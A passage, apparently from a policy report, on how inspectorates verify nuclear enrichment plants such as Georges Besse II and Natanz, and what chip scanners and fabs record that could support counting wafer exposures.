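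### What changed for the inspectors

Under the new approach, the IAEA no longer needs monthly inspections at Georges Besse II, and Orano no longer has to hold cylinders for them. Inspectors still verify the full inventory once a year, with one visit beforehand to review the year's data and another afterwards to finish the checks. They also verify the plant's design and make unannounced visits. During the annual inventory, Orano can leave cylinders connected to the process, because the load cells show how much is in them.

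Inspectors still count cylinders, check their tags, weigh them and take samples. They make a smaller, fixed number of radiation measurements, mainly to test the quality of the collected data. The server gives them a weight and an enrichment for every product and tails cylinder, whereas they previously relied on a random sample.

The IAEA has cut its inspection effort at the plant by 60%, measured in person-days, while Euratom's effort is unchanged. Euratom's inspectors visit more often than the IAEA's, look after the computer system and carry out physical checks that the IAEA then authenticates, so some of the IAEA's saving depends on Euratom's continued presence. If each inspectorate had started with 100 person-days a year, the total would have fallen by 30%, from 200 to 140. A country without a regional inspectorate might have to pay for those visits in some other way.

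The system was also useful during the Covid-19 pandemic, when travel restrictions kept inspectors away. They still retrieved the data and calculated accurate balances for long periods. Vial and colleagues conclude that the approach reduces the risk of losing continuity of knowledge while inspectors are absent. The system preserved a record that monthly inspections could not have provided. But when inspectors visit less often, they have less physical evidence that the record is genuine, so the pandemic tested the server's reliability better than its resistance to cheating.

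Vial and colleagues also argue that the new approach greatly increases the chance of detecting secret production. During an unannounced visit, inspectors could previously confirm only that the number of connected feed cylinders matched the declaration, because the cylinders had no unique identification. Now all the feed and withdrawal stations have continuous monitoring. The argument holds if the operator doesn't falsify the data, or falsifies it carelessly, but Vial and colleagues don't give a detection probability for an operator who falsifies it well.

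Orano also had reasons to like the system. Darphin, Bonino and Oddou's *Pre-NRTA systems*, a conference abstract from the company and the French Euratom office, reports that the partners had already used it successfully in four annual inventories. The three expected that using it for monthly inspections would bring everyone more reliability and flexibility. They also mention a related system then being set up at Orano's La Hague reprocessing plant, which would send raw data to Euratom in Luxembourg over an encrypted connection.

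### Where custody begins

Data from Georges Besse II passes through weight controllers and logic controllers before it reaches the inspectors. Orano owns these controllers, and its staff could reprogram them. At Springfields, by contrast, the EDAS boxes copied and signed data on the instrument's own cable. Oak Ridge's earlier work on load cells had listed the point at which the IAEA takes custody as something any such system would need to settle.

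Vial and colleagues consider unannounced visits essential because inspectors need confidence that data collected in their absence is genuine and shows how the plant actually ran. In their view, custody, consistency checks and physical inspection together provide the proof.

Because extracting data close to the sensors took a lot of money and effort, mostly for cybersecurity, they suggest that inspectors at other plants could copy the weights from the central system that supervises the whole plant. The data would have to go into the inspectorates' custody continuously and in real time, and making sure it was authentic might require additional measures, including the presence of inspectors. Inspector Studio could process the data in the same way wherever it came from.

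This is a reasonable trade if the operator already controls everything up to the diode. An adversary as capable as the IAEA normally assumes could reprogram the logic controllers as well as the central system. But cheating would be easier in the central system, where one program could adjust all the weights and enrichments together. The cross-checks would then deter less, and verification would depend more on how often inspectors came and what they measured themselves.

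The French case is also a fairly easy test. France already has nuclear weapons, so it has little reason to divert uranium secretly from a commercial plant, and its authorities spent years helping to build the system. Georges Besse II shows that inspectorates can save effort by using operator data in routine work at a very large plant, but it has not shown that the same method would catch a determined cheat.

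Orano is now enlarging the plant, and its *Progress on Georges Besse 2 plant extension project* describes four new modules that will join the existing fourteen, starting in 2028. According to World Nuclear News' *EU funding for French enrichment plant expansion*, Orano gave notice of the project under the Euratom Treaty in September 2023 and the European Commission gave a positive opinion in October 2024, before the new Euratom safeguards regulation took effect. The Commission says the regulation extends early safeguards planning to major modifications as well as new plants. Construction would be a good time to install separate sensors for the inspectors, but there appears to be no public account of how the new modules will connect to the server.

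The regulation also requires companies that keep their accounting and operating records electronically to make them available in that form. This makes the records easier to check, but the operator still controls them, whereas the EC Server takes a copy that the operator can't change.

### The plan for Louisiana Enrichment Services

The IAEA considered a similar approach for a plant that Louisiana Energy Services (LES), a Urenco subsidiary, was building at Eunice, New Mexico. (Sandia's slides call the company Louisiana Enrichment Services.) In June 2009, IAEA officials met representatives of Urenco and the US government in Vienna. *IAEA/Safeguards* (2009), a leaked diplomatic cable from the American mission there, reports that the IAEA officials were interested only if the United States paid and if they could try out methods that would be useful elsewhere, for example in Iran.

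They proposed using the operator's load cells, accountancy scales and mass spectrometers, together with mailbox declarations, random inspections and enrichment monitors on the unit headers. Alain Lebrun, who later co-wrote the paper on Georges Besse II, said authenticating every data stream would be far too expensive, and expected the IAEA to authenticate only the data from the accountancy scales. The agency hoped to need 30 person-days of inspection a year at LES. Urenco's European plants took about 120, and officials thought new measures might cut that by 40%.

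Peter Friend, Urenco's director of safeguards and security, was generally supportive but called the proposal a "long shopping list". Several of his concerns were about information:

- Enrichment measurements precise enough to detect a year's diversion of one significant quantity might reveal classified centrifuge performance.
- Urenco might not be willing to share its mass spectrometer data.
- The declared data should stay at the plant and not go to Vienna.
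- The IAEA should not learn about operating problems before the operator did.

Friend also asked what would happen if the operator's data system failed. He did not want new safeguards to delay the plant's opening, and he thought it a little unfair to single out Urenco's American plant when competitors were planning their own.

By 2011, as Damico describes it, the draft plan depended on software called a data filter. It would take the agreed types of data from the plant's network at the agreed intervals and hold back everything else. The operator would probably write the filter, since it would run on the operator's network, and the IAEA would have to trust that it delivered everything the two sides had negotiated. The filter would make it easy to leave out an awkward reading or substitute a false one, even if the original measurement was accurate.

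Damico compares the plan with the K-Area Material Storage facility in South Carolina, which holds nuclear material under IAEA inspection. The operator's system there also stores and filters data for the agency, but the data comes from IAEA seals that authenticate and number each message at the source, so inspectors can tell if a message is false or missing. Most of the LES data would have had no such protection, and the plant's existing systems might not have been able to carry authentication data.

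The plan also left open how to move the data out of the plant. With an air gap, which keeps the two networks separate, someone would transfer the data from time to time. A data diode would allow almost immediate transfers, leaving the operator less time to alter them. Georges Besse II eventually used a diode.

The IAEA does not appear to have put the plan into practice. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) FAQ, *IAEA Safeguards*, last updated in December 2020, lists the plant among those that send accounting data to the IAEA without IAEA inspections. Hanks (2014) explains in *Impact of Selection of a Nuclear Facility in the United States* that the operator reports its inventory and material flows to a national database, which converts the reports to the IAEA's format, and the NRC then forwards them to the IAEA. IAEA staff may visit only to verify the plant's design. If the IAEA fully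 selected the plant, they could carry out routine inspections and have unannounced access, but the IAEA has no obligation to select an American plant.

This is near the bottom of the scale of control for the IAEA, which receives declarations but cannot inspect the records and material behind them, although the US regulator carries out its own inspections. That outcome does not show that the technical plan would have failed, because the IAEA had mainly been interested in developing methods for other countries.

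The plant, now called Urenco USA, has since moved towards more sensitive work. In October 2024, Urenco announced that the US Department of Energy had selected it for an award to enrich high-assay low-enriched uranium, which contains 5% to 20% uranium-235. There appears to be no public report that the IAEA has begun inspections there.

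## What happens when a state removes the instruments?

At Georges Besse II, Orano and the French authorities helped build the inspectors' system, and they benefit from keeping it running. At Natanz in Iran, the IAEA had its own well-protected OLEM enrichment monitor, but its place in the plant depended on a political deal. When the deal broke down, Iran ended the arrangement, and the monitor was removed in June 2022. Three years later, after Israeli and American attacks, inspectors lost access to the plant.

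### The monitor at Natanz

In July 2015, Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The deal capped Iran's uranium enrichment at 3.67%, among other limits. The IAEA was not a party to the deal but took on checking Iran's compliance. It sped up its work on OLEM for this purpose and installed the monitor in January 2016, just before the limits took effect.

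According to the IAEA, sealed boxes held all the components, special tubing linked them, and special paint would show any attempt at tampering. The system could run on batteries. A computer in a sealed cabinet on the site calculated the enrichment, stored the results and sent out encrypted data. The pressure sensor was apparently inside one of the sealed boxes, so the IAEA does not seem to have relied on the operator's gauge at Natanz.

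The United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018, and a year later Iran began to drop its commitments one by one. On 8 July 2019, Iran told the agency that its product was at about 4.5%. The IAEA (2019) reported that its monitors confirmed the same day that enrichment was above 3.67%. Inspectors also took samples, which take longer to analyze in a laboratory. OLEM worked in a real plant, but it had not caught a secret breach, because Iran had announced the change the day before.

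### Recording without looking

On 23 February 2021, Iran stopped carrying out the deal altogether. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) describes the temporary arrangement the agency then made with Iran's atomic energy organisation. The instruments would keep running and the IAEA would service them every three months, but the data would stay in Iran under seal. If Iran returned to the deal, the agency could use the data to recover its continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record that lets inspectors vouch for what happened between visits.

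The arrangement covered OLEM, the cameras that the IAEA had installed for the deal, and a flow monitor at the Khondab heavy water plant. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen and is used in some reactors that are well suited to making plutonium. Many of the cameras monitored workshops that made centrifuge parts.

This arrangement was better than switching everything off, but the IAEA could not examine the evidence it was collecting. In June 2021 an incident at a workshop in Karaj damaged some of the agency's equipment and destroyed data. Iran did not let the IAEA install replacement cameras there until December, and the agency could not rule out production at the workshop in the meantime. Even if Iran had handed over every surviving recording, the IAEA could no longer have fully reconstructed the production of centrifuge parts since February 2021. It could only have checked whether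 Iran's declarations were consistent with the remaining evidence.

### The right to keep an instrument in place

On 8 June 2022, Iran wrote to the IAEA that OLEM, the Khondab flow monitor and the deal's 27 cameras went "beyond" its safeguards agreement and would have to be removed. It asked the agency to send inspectors to do this. The next day, inspectors took down the cameras at a research centre in Tehran and two workshops in Isfahan, and stored them and their data at the same sites under IAEA seals. They removed the rest of the equipment later that month.

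The instruments were removed without anyone having to break a seal or forge a signature. Owning the equipment let the IAEA control what was inside the boxes, but gave it no right to leave them on Iran's pipes and walls.

The agency described the equipment much as Iran did. In its report, it called the deal's measures voluntary and distinguished the 27 cameras from those that inspectors needed under the safeguards agreement, which has bound Iran since 1974. An earlier article in the IAEA's bulletin described the deal's measures as going even further than the Additional Protocol, a separate agreement that gives inspectors wider access to sites and information. The Director General, Rafael Grossi, was "gravely concerned" about the removal and appealed to Iran to cooperate, but the report does not describe the removal as a breach of the safeguards agreement.

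For a firmer position, an inspectorate would need a binding agreement that gives it the right to install, service and replace a particular instrument, and that states how long the right lasts. If the instrument is there only under a political deal, inspectors should expect to lose it when the deal ends.

### Why three to four weeks?

The IAEA estimated in June 2022 that it had three to four weeks to put the equipment back. If it did so in that time and the stored data stayed under seal, it might still be able to judge whether Iran's declarations matched the monitoring data. After a longer gap, it would need "significantly more stringent safeguards measures". The report does not list those measures or explain how the agency arrived at the estimate of three to four weeks.

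The likely reason is that a short gap limits how much a state could have made unobserved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the recordings showed the workshops producing parts for 100 centrifuges a month. If the cameras were off for four weeks, inspectors would be unsure about roughly 100 machines. After three years, they would be unsure about 3,600 if the workshops kept the same pace. Iran's declared plants averaged about 160 centrifuges per cascade in June 2025, so 3,600 would fill more than twenty cascades. A long gap also gives a state time to open another workshop that inspectors have never seen.

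The equipment did not go back within four weeks, and there is no sign that it has since.

### Authentic, retrievable and complete

Cryptography and seals only make data authentic. For the data to be useful, inspectors must also be able to retrieve it, and it must cover the whole period and all the places that matter.

Before February 2021, the IAEA could retrieve OLEM's results because they were sent from Natanz over an encrypted link. The recordings made over the next fifteen months may well be authentic, but the IAEA could retrieve them only with Iran's agreement, and the losses at Karaj made them incomplete. There is no data from the removed instruments after June 2022.

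The stored recordings may not have survived. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that the attacks of June 2025 hit a building at the Tehran research centre and a centrifuge workshop in Isfahan. The cameras and data from 2022 had been stored at those sites. There appears to be no public account of what happened to them.

If the instruments had kept sending copies to Vienna, the IAEA would have had everything they recorded up to their removal. Iran would probably have refused, since keeping the data at home gave it something to bargain with. A compromise might be to keep an encrypted copy in a third country and release the key only when both sides had met agreed conditions. That would protect the data from fire, bombing and seizure, though inspectors would still have to wait for the key.

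### What the IAEA cannot restore

According to the same IAEA report, the 2022 removal cost the agency its continuity of knowledge about the production and current stocks of:

- centrifuges;
- centrifuge rotors and bellows, the flexible joints between rotor tubes;
- heavy water;
- uranium ore concentrate, the processed ore from which plants make UF6.

The agency considers this loss permanent. Inspectors could later count every centrifuge Iran showed them, but they could not tell from that count whether Iran had built others and put them elsewhere.

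Enriched uranium was not on that list. Inspectors continued to visit the enrichment plants under the safeguards agreement for another three years, so they could still measure the material and take samples. They last visited the main Natanz plant on 27 May 2025 and the Fordow plant on 10 June. Losing OLEM mainly made measurements of enriched uranium slower and less frequent. OLEM would not have measured Iran's most sensitive production anyway. It had been installed in the main Natanz plant, which by June 2025 was producing uranium enriched up to 5%, while Fordow and a pilot plant at Natanz were producing uranium enriched up to 60%.

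### The loss of access after June 2025

Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement, and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. On 2 July, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation.

| | Loss of instruments, 2022 | Loss of access, from 2025 |
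|---|---|---|
| Immediate cause | Iran's decision | Military attacks, then Iran's refusal of access |
| Legal basis of the lost measures | The 2015 deal | The safeguards agreement, still in force |
| Main gap in knowledge | Centrifuges, heavy water and ore concentrate | Amount and location of enriched uranium |
| Prospect of recovery | None, according to the IAEA | Depends on access to the material |

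The IAEA at least has a good starting figure for the uranium. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium when the attacks began, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%. The agency had verified all but 8 kg of that 440.9 kg. This material contains up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's 25 kg detection goal.

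If inspectors return, they can measure whatever uranium they find and compare it with these figures. They might not be able to explain a shortfall, since the missing material could be under rubble, in another building or in a secret plant. The longer the gap in monitoring lasts, the harder it will be to tell which explanation is right.

Inspectors regained some access for a while. In September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. By November, inspectors had visited many of the sites that the attacks had not hit, according to the IAEA (2025). Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board adopted a resolution demanding more information. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the agency stopped its inspections once more.

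Without inspectors or instruments on the ground, the IAEA has been relying on commercial satellite images. In February 2026 it told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20% and 60%. Such images can show activity, but not whether a truck is carrying a cylinder of UF6.

According to the IAEA's September report, inspectors had not had access to any nuclear facility since visiting the Bushehr power plant in early June. They returned to Bushehr on 12–15 September (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*). When the board met in November, Bushehr was still the only place they had inspected that quarter (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

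In its latest report, a confidential one dated 13 November 2026, the agency also says it is increasingly concerned about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant the day before the 2025 attacks, and inspectors had planned to visit it on the day the attacks began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

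### Who is responsible for the silence?

Iran says the attacks, and American threats of more, have made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argued in November that blaming Iran for the lost monitoring reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. Iran also worries about leaks. Liechtenstein reports that Iran complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme.

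The IAEA acknowledges that the attacks created an unprecedented situation but says Iran cannot suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances. The UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, adds that no technical or safety reason now prevents inspectors from visiting the damaged sites.

Iran's argument is somewhat persuasive for the first weeks after an attack, when the IAEA itself judged that inspectors should leave, but it is much weaker as a reason for withholding information about the uranium for well over a year. The fear of another attack is harder to dismiss, because an accurate report of where the uranium is could also help an attacker choose targets. The IAEA has suggested "technical and gradual measures" to bring inspectors back.

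### An agreed response to silence

The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium. By mid-November 2026, inspectors had not made one in Iran for seventeen months. The safeguards agreement gave the agency grounds to insist on access but no quick way to get it.

The political response was slow even in an older dispute. On 12 June 2025, the day before the attacks, the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its obligations by failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities. The board did not vote to report Iran to the UN Security Council until 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months later. The four Western governments say the delay was meant to give Iran more chances to cooperate. The vote was 23 to 3, but Russia and China voted against, and either can veto action in the Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN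 Security Council* (2026) therefore calls action there unlikely.

An agreement could specify in advance what happens when data stops arriving. It might give the state a few days to restore the connection, then require it to admit inspectors, and suspend some benefit under the agreement if it refused. The deadline would have to be shorter than the time a state would need to make or move something important. For centrifuge production in Iran, the IAEA's estimate of three to four weeks was a deadline of this kind, but no automatic consequence followed when it passed.

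The first steps should not depend on deciding who is at fault. An instrument can stop sending data because of a power cut, an accident, an attack or a deliberate order, and inspectors may need to visit the site to find out which. The same would be true of a scanner in a chip factory. If inspectors first had to prove that the state was to blame, the state could delay them by refusing to let them visit.

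## What do scanners and fabs record, and who receives it?

No inspectorate has an instrument on a scanner, so a state has nothing to remove. But scanners and fabs already record their own work in great detail, because a small fault can ruin many expensive wafers. According to ASML's *Our business strategy*, the company's lithography systems produce real-time data from more than 100,000 sensors and actuators (devices that move or adjust parts). Some data stays in the scanner's logs, some goes to the fab's production system, and some reaches the scanner's maker through a remote service link.

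### One wafer's trip through a scanner

A wafer ready for its twelfth layer arrives at the scanner in a carrier with the rest of its lot, a group of wafers (often 25) that moves through the fab together. The fab's computer sends the scanner a job that lists the wafers and names the recipe, the program of settings for that layer. One setting is the dose, the light energy that reaches each square centimetre of the wafer. The scanner also has to fetch the right mask.

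*Photolithography Control System* (2024) describes the next steps. The scanner loads the wafer onto a moving table and aligns it with the mask, so that the new pattern lines up with the earlier ones. It then adjusts the wafer's height and tilt to keep the surface in focus. During exposure, the mask and wafer move in sync in opposite directions while a control system regulates the dose. The scanner then unloads the wafer. A wafer can go through this process for up to 30 layers.

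| Information | Where the record starts | What it could tell an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer and lot identity | Fab's production system | Which wafers the fab sent to the machine |
| Mask identity | Fab's production system and scanner | Which pattern the fab says it printed |
| Recipe name | Fab's production system | Which product and layer the job was for |
| Dose, focus and alignment | Scanner | That an exposure took place, and how |
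| Start and end times | Both | Whether the machine was busier than declared |
| Faults | Scanner | Whether a machine reported as broken really was |
| Light-source use | Scanner | Roughly how much exposing the machine did |

Some of these settings apply to individual shots, the small fields that a scanner prints one after another. Nikon Precision's *Options and Upgrades* describes a function that adjusts dose, focus and levelling separately for up to 255 shots.

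Quality checks cover fewer wafers than alignment does. MathWorks reports that ASML's machines could measure overlay (how well one layer lines up with another) on only about 24% of wafers, so ASML trained a neural network to estimate overlay for every wafer from the alignment data. For counting wafers, alignment records would therefore be more useful to an inspector than overlay measurements.

The light source could provide a separate check. In ASML's latest commercial EUV machines, a laser hits 60,000 droplets of tin a second, turning each into plasma that emits the light. *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023) gives a specification of at least 220 wafers an hour for the NXE:3800E scanner. At that speed, each wafer takes about 16 seconds, or nearly a million droplets. If the machine counts droplets or laser pulses, hidden wafers should raise the count. The check would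 be rough, because the dose varies between layers and the source may also fire during calibration.

### The machine's own logs

*Feature Selection for Fault Detection and Prediction based on Event Log Analysis* (Li and van Leeuwen, 2022) uses logs from twelve lithography machines. Each message gives the machine, an event code, a severity level, a description, and the date and time to the second. Each machine's logs had between about 23,000 and 107,000 messages, with 215 to 437 kinds of event.

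Li and van Leeuwen wanted to detect faults in the robots that load and unload wafers. Their software found the fault in five of the twelve machines when it used every kind of event, and in eleven when they narrowed the data to the 40 most relevant kinds. Some of the events came from other parts of the scanner, because a fault in one part can trigger messages in others.

This could make a wafer harder to hide, because someone who lowered a wafer counter might leave traces of the wafer in messages about the robots, the stage or the light source. But Li and van Leeuwen tested their method on real faults, in logs that nobody had tried to edit. Inspectors would also have to learn which of several hundred codes mean that the scanner has exposed a wafer, and the maker is best placed to explain them.

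Engineers designed these logs to help find faults. *Anomaly detection and diagnosis in ASML event log using attentional LSTM network* (2019), a thesis from Delft University of Technology, describes how ASML's test system continuously records all activity to help trace the causes of failures. A log can work very well for that purpose even if nothing protects it from tampering by its owner.

### The fab's production system

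A fab tracks its lots with software called a manufacturing execution system. *Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing* (2026) uses records from a working Seagate fab to look for bottlenecks. The 10,865 records cover 22 lots between June and August 2025, and each has 40 columns describing how one lot went through one step. The typical route through the fab had 646 steps.

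Each record splits the time a lot spent at a step into 14 parts, such as processing and waiting. The parts should add up to the total, but in about 4% of the records (more than 400) they don't, and there is no suggestion that anyone was cheating. Inspectors should therefore expect some discrepancies in honest production data, and would need to know the normal rate before treating one as suspicious.

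Product details, recipe information and yields (the share of chips that work) were removed from Seagate's data before the researchers received it. Companies regard these as secrets, and an inspector would need them most to work out what a fab was making.

The thesis *Modelling and Control of Production Systems based on Observed Inter-event Times* (2022) uses data from the German company Bosch that includes recipe names. The raw data has more than 17 million rows recording the movement of lots between production steps. The recipes are specific to products, so someone with a key to the names could tell the products apart. But the fab chooses the names, so if it ran a secret product under an ordinary name, the record would look normal.

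Both data sets come from production lines for 200 mm wafers. Advanced chips are made on 300 mm wafers in highly automated fabs, whose records are probably at least as detailed.

### How scanner data reaches the fab's computers

Fabs buy machines from many companies, so they need a common language for them. SEMI, the chip industry's main trade association, publishes voluntary standards for this. Toyoshima, in *Tutorial Overview of the SEMI Software Standard GEM300*, explains the group of standards that automated 300 mm fabs use, and PDF Solutions' *Introduction to the SEMI E30* adds the one for masks. The main standards for a scanner are:

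- E5, which defines the messages, and E30, which sets out how a machine should use them;
- E37, usually called HSMS, which carries the messages over a network;
- E40, for recipes and processing jobs, and E94, which groups those jobs;
- E87 for carriers, E90 for wafers and E109 for masks.

Another standard, E148, covers synchronising clocks. Inspectors would need accurate clocks to match an exposure in the scanner's log with a lot in the production system.

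Under SEMI's E90 standard, last revised in November 2025, the factory's system manages the information about each wafer, while the machine provides the tracking services. The wafer ID in a scanner's log may therefore repeat what the fab's computer sent. Unless the scanner reads a mark on the wafer itself, its log and the fab's records don't independently confirm the wafer's identity.

The link between them is also poorly protected. HSMS dates from 1995. In SEMI's *Standards New Activity Report Form (SNARF)* (2025), an industry task force acknowledges that messages sent this way are open to spying, tampering and impersonation. Neither the scanner nor the fab's computer can verify the other's identity. If no computer is connected, any software that has the scanner's network address, port and device number can connect to the scanner.

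A fab can reduce the risk by running HSMS inside an encrypted private network. That may be enough for a company that mainly worries about outsiders, but an inspector has to worry that the company's own staff could connect another computer to the line and change the reported wafer count before it reaches the production system.

The task force has proposed a secure version that uses TLS, the same encryption that protects websites. PDF Solutions' *North America Information & Control Committee Spring 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the proposal failed a vote because of a minor procedural point, although the group broadly agreed on the technical direction. SEMI scheduled a vote on a revised version for August and September, and the committee was due to decide in October.

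Even if fabs adopt TLS, it only protects messages in transit. Both ends share the session keys, so the fab could still forge a message later. Inspectors would need digital signatures, like those of the EDAS boxes at Springfields, to rule that out.

Some fabs also collect more detailed data through a newer interface called EDA. According to SEMI's *From Static Compliance to Operational Proof* (2026), one of the EDA standards, E132, requires programs to prove their identity before receiving data and lets the fab control what each one can see. EDA is a better starting point for an inspectorate, since the fab could give inspectors an account limited to a few agreed figures. But E132 doesn't show that the data sent to them is true.

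Other SEMI standards cover the security of the machine's computers. E187, published in 2022, sets basic requirements for new equipment, and E191, published in 2024, requires a machine to report the state of its computers. The first version of E191 covered little more than the name and version of the operating system. A proposed extension would add open network ports, running programs, user accounts and other details, but its support was uncertain in spring 2026. By then, chipmakers had withdrawn their support for E188, a standard meant to keep malware out when equipment is delivered or serviced.

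Inspectors would want the extra information in E191 because new software can change what a scanner records. Fabs want it too. The SEMI article argues that a fab needs new evidence of a machine's condition after every repair, update or remote session, not just a certificate issued at delivery. An inspectorate could perhaps use the same evidence, though an altered machine might send a false report about its own software.

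### What ASML sees from outside

Gerhardt (2025), in *A World-Wide-Secure-Web*, gives an unusually clear account of ASML's remote service link. Gerhardt, an ASML systems engineer, told a conference in December 2025 that the company has used a system called secureWISE since 2005 and that it supports all ASML equipment. Through it, ASML's staff can:

- download files from a machine, either when they need them or on a schedule;
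- monitor the machine's performance automatically, day and night;
- view its screen, and take control of it if the operator approves;
- send authorised commands to the machine.

The amount of machine data has tripled in ten years. ASML (2026) says its systems generate terabytes of data, and the company has begun using AI to search error logs and service records for the causes of faults. In early trials, the AI found certain faults more than 70% faster than before and as accurately as engineers.

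PDF Solutions, the American company that owns secureWISE, describes the route in *secureWISE Balancing Security and Access in Semiconductor Manufacturing*. A server at each fab checks who is connecting, limits what they can do and logs their activity. Equipment logs go out and software updates come in through this server, with two layers of encryption. PDF Solutions' *secureWISE Data Sheet* claims that nearly all 300 mm production fabs and more than 50 equipment makers are connected.

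The fab decides how much access equipment makers get to its machines and data. *Telit IoT Solutions Allow Remote Access to Equipment*, from everything RF, describes the fab as having full control over which machines a maker can reach, and how and when. PDF Solutions' *Secure Remote Access to Semiconductor Equipment* adds that fabs can control access to their process data and recipes. ASML's account of a support engineer in Arizona fits this description. The engineer studies data from faulty machines remotely, but has to justify any request for more time on a machine and treats the customer's information as sensitive.

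A fab has good reason to share data on the condition of its machines because, according to ASML's *Customer support*, a stopped machine costs thousands of euros a minute. The fab has much less reason to share the names of its lots, masks and products. ASML doesn't appear to publish a list of the data it receives, so outsiders can't tell how often those names leave the site.

ASML knows how many wafers its customers expose. In slides, Maas and colleagues at ASML reported that the total for its main EUV machines grew from 4 million wafers in 2018 to 124 million in early 2023. They also gave the highest daily and weekly output of a single machine, and reported that 51 machines each exposed more than half a million wafers in 2022. ASML must have had counts for individual machines to produce these figures, but the slides don't show whether the machines sent the counts automatically or customers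 supplied them.

*Assessing EUV Wafer Output* (Chen, 2023), an outside analysis, estimates quarterly output by fitting a smooth curve to five published totals. This type of curve can pass exactly through any five points, so the good fit is no evidence that the quarterly estimates are right. Inspectors would need the actual counts from each machine.

They would also need to know which wafers a count includes. ASML reports that its newest type of EUV machine, called High-NA, has processed more than a million wafers at Intel Foundry. That figure includes wafers used for tests and research as well as those made into chips for sale.

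### DUV scanners and other makers

DUV scanners can use the same link as EUV scanners because secureWISE supports all ASML equipment, but some may not be connected. In 2026, during a dispute over a possible missing EUV machine, ASML told American officials that it could automatically detect any loss of connection across its EUV fleet, according to TechSpot. It made no such claim about DUV. ASML has thousands of machines in the field, most of them DUV, and customers can keep older models running with less help from ASML. An inspectorate should probably expect more gaps in the DUV data.

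Much less is public about the other makers. Nikon's scanners have shot-by-shot settings, so they work with the same kind of detailed data as ASML's, but the settings don't show how much of that data Nikon receives. Some of the 50 or more companies on secureWISE may make scanners, but the number alone doesn't identify them. It is also unclear what data Canon and the Chinese makers can see after a customer has installed their machines.

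If inspectors relied on data from scanner makers, they would need a separate arrangement with each one, including Chinese companies that may have to answer to the government under inspection. Data from fabs would depend less on who built the scanner, because SEMI wrote the E90 standard for any machine that handles wafers.

### Can ASML switch off a scanner?

In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. Two unnamed people said ASML had reassured Dutch officials that it could do this remotely, according to the version the South China Morning Post published as *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. Other outlets carried the same story, including the Bangkok Post as *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, so the many versions are a single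 account.

The account is plausible because Gerhardt's slides confirm that ASML can send commands to its machines. However, the slides don't mention a command that disables a machine, and the news report doesn't explain how the shut-off would work. The reported shut-off also applied only to EUV machines. Evertiq's *ASML* points out that a remote switch might not be necessary, since EUV machines would stop working without technicians to maintain them.

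For an inspectorate, a link that carries commands is very different from one that carries only measurements. A strictly one-way measurement channel can give false readings or stop working, but nobody can use it to change what the scanner does. A service link lets the maker install new software, including the software that writes the logs. An intruder with access to the link might be able to do the same, or stop production.

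The threat of a shut-off also gives the customer a reason to disconnect. Suppose a fab's government expected a conflict and ordered the fab to unplug the service link so that nobody abroad could stop its scanners. Inspectors who received their data through that link would lose it when they most wanted it, even if the fab had nothing to hide. With a separate one-way outlet, such as the data diode at Georges Besse II, the fab could block outside commands and still send inspectors the measurements.

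The fab's own link with the scanner would not solve this problem, because it also carries commands. According to Kontron AIS's *SEMI E40*, the fab's computer can use E40 to start, stop, pause, resume or abort a job. Inspectors would need a copy of the data from that link, without being able to send messages back.

### Counting exposures

Here, an exposure means one wafer going through a scanner once for one layer. With a reliable count of exposures, inspectors could check how many wafers a fab had made. Like the uranium balance at an enrichment plant, this check compares two figures that should agree.

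Suppose a fab declares that it made 20,000 wafers in a month, each with 20 EUV exposures. It also declares 2% rework, which means that it had to strip and repeat 2% of the exposures because of mistakes. The scanners should then have recorded

20,000 × 20 × 1.02 = 408,000 exposures

If the fab secretly made another 1,000 wafers in the same way, these would add 1,000 × 20 × 1.02 = 20,400 exposures. The total would be 428,400, which is 5% too high.

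Inspectors could not find this surplus from the scanners' capacity alone. In 2022, the best EUV machine averaged more than 2,900 wafers a day for a week. At that rate, one machine could do all 20,400 hidden exposures in seven days. A machine that exposes half a million wafers a year averages about 1,400 a day, so even a busy fab may have enough spare capacity. Inspectors would need the actual count from every machine, including any that the fab reported as out of service.

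A surplus of 5% also has several innocent explanations, and some deceptions would leave no surplus at all.

| What happened | Exposures recorded |
|---|---|
| The fab made 20,000 wafers, as declared | 408,000 |
| It also made 1,000 hidden wafers | 428,400 |
| It made no hidden wafers, but each wafer needed 21 exposures | 428,400 |
| It made no hidden wafers, but rework was 7.1% | 428,400 |
| It made no hidden wafers, but took 2,000 extra ones halfway through their EUV layers, to finish next month | 428,400 |
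| It printed a different chip on 1,000 of the declared wafers, with the same number of layers | 408,000 |

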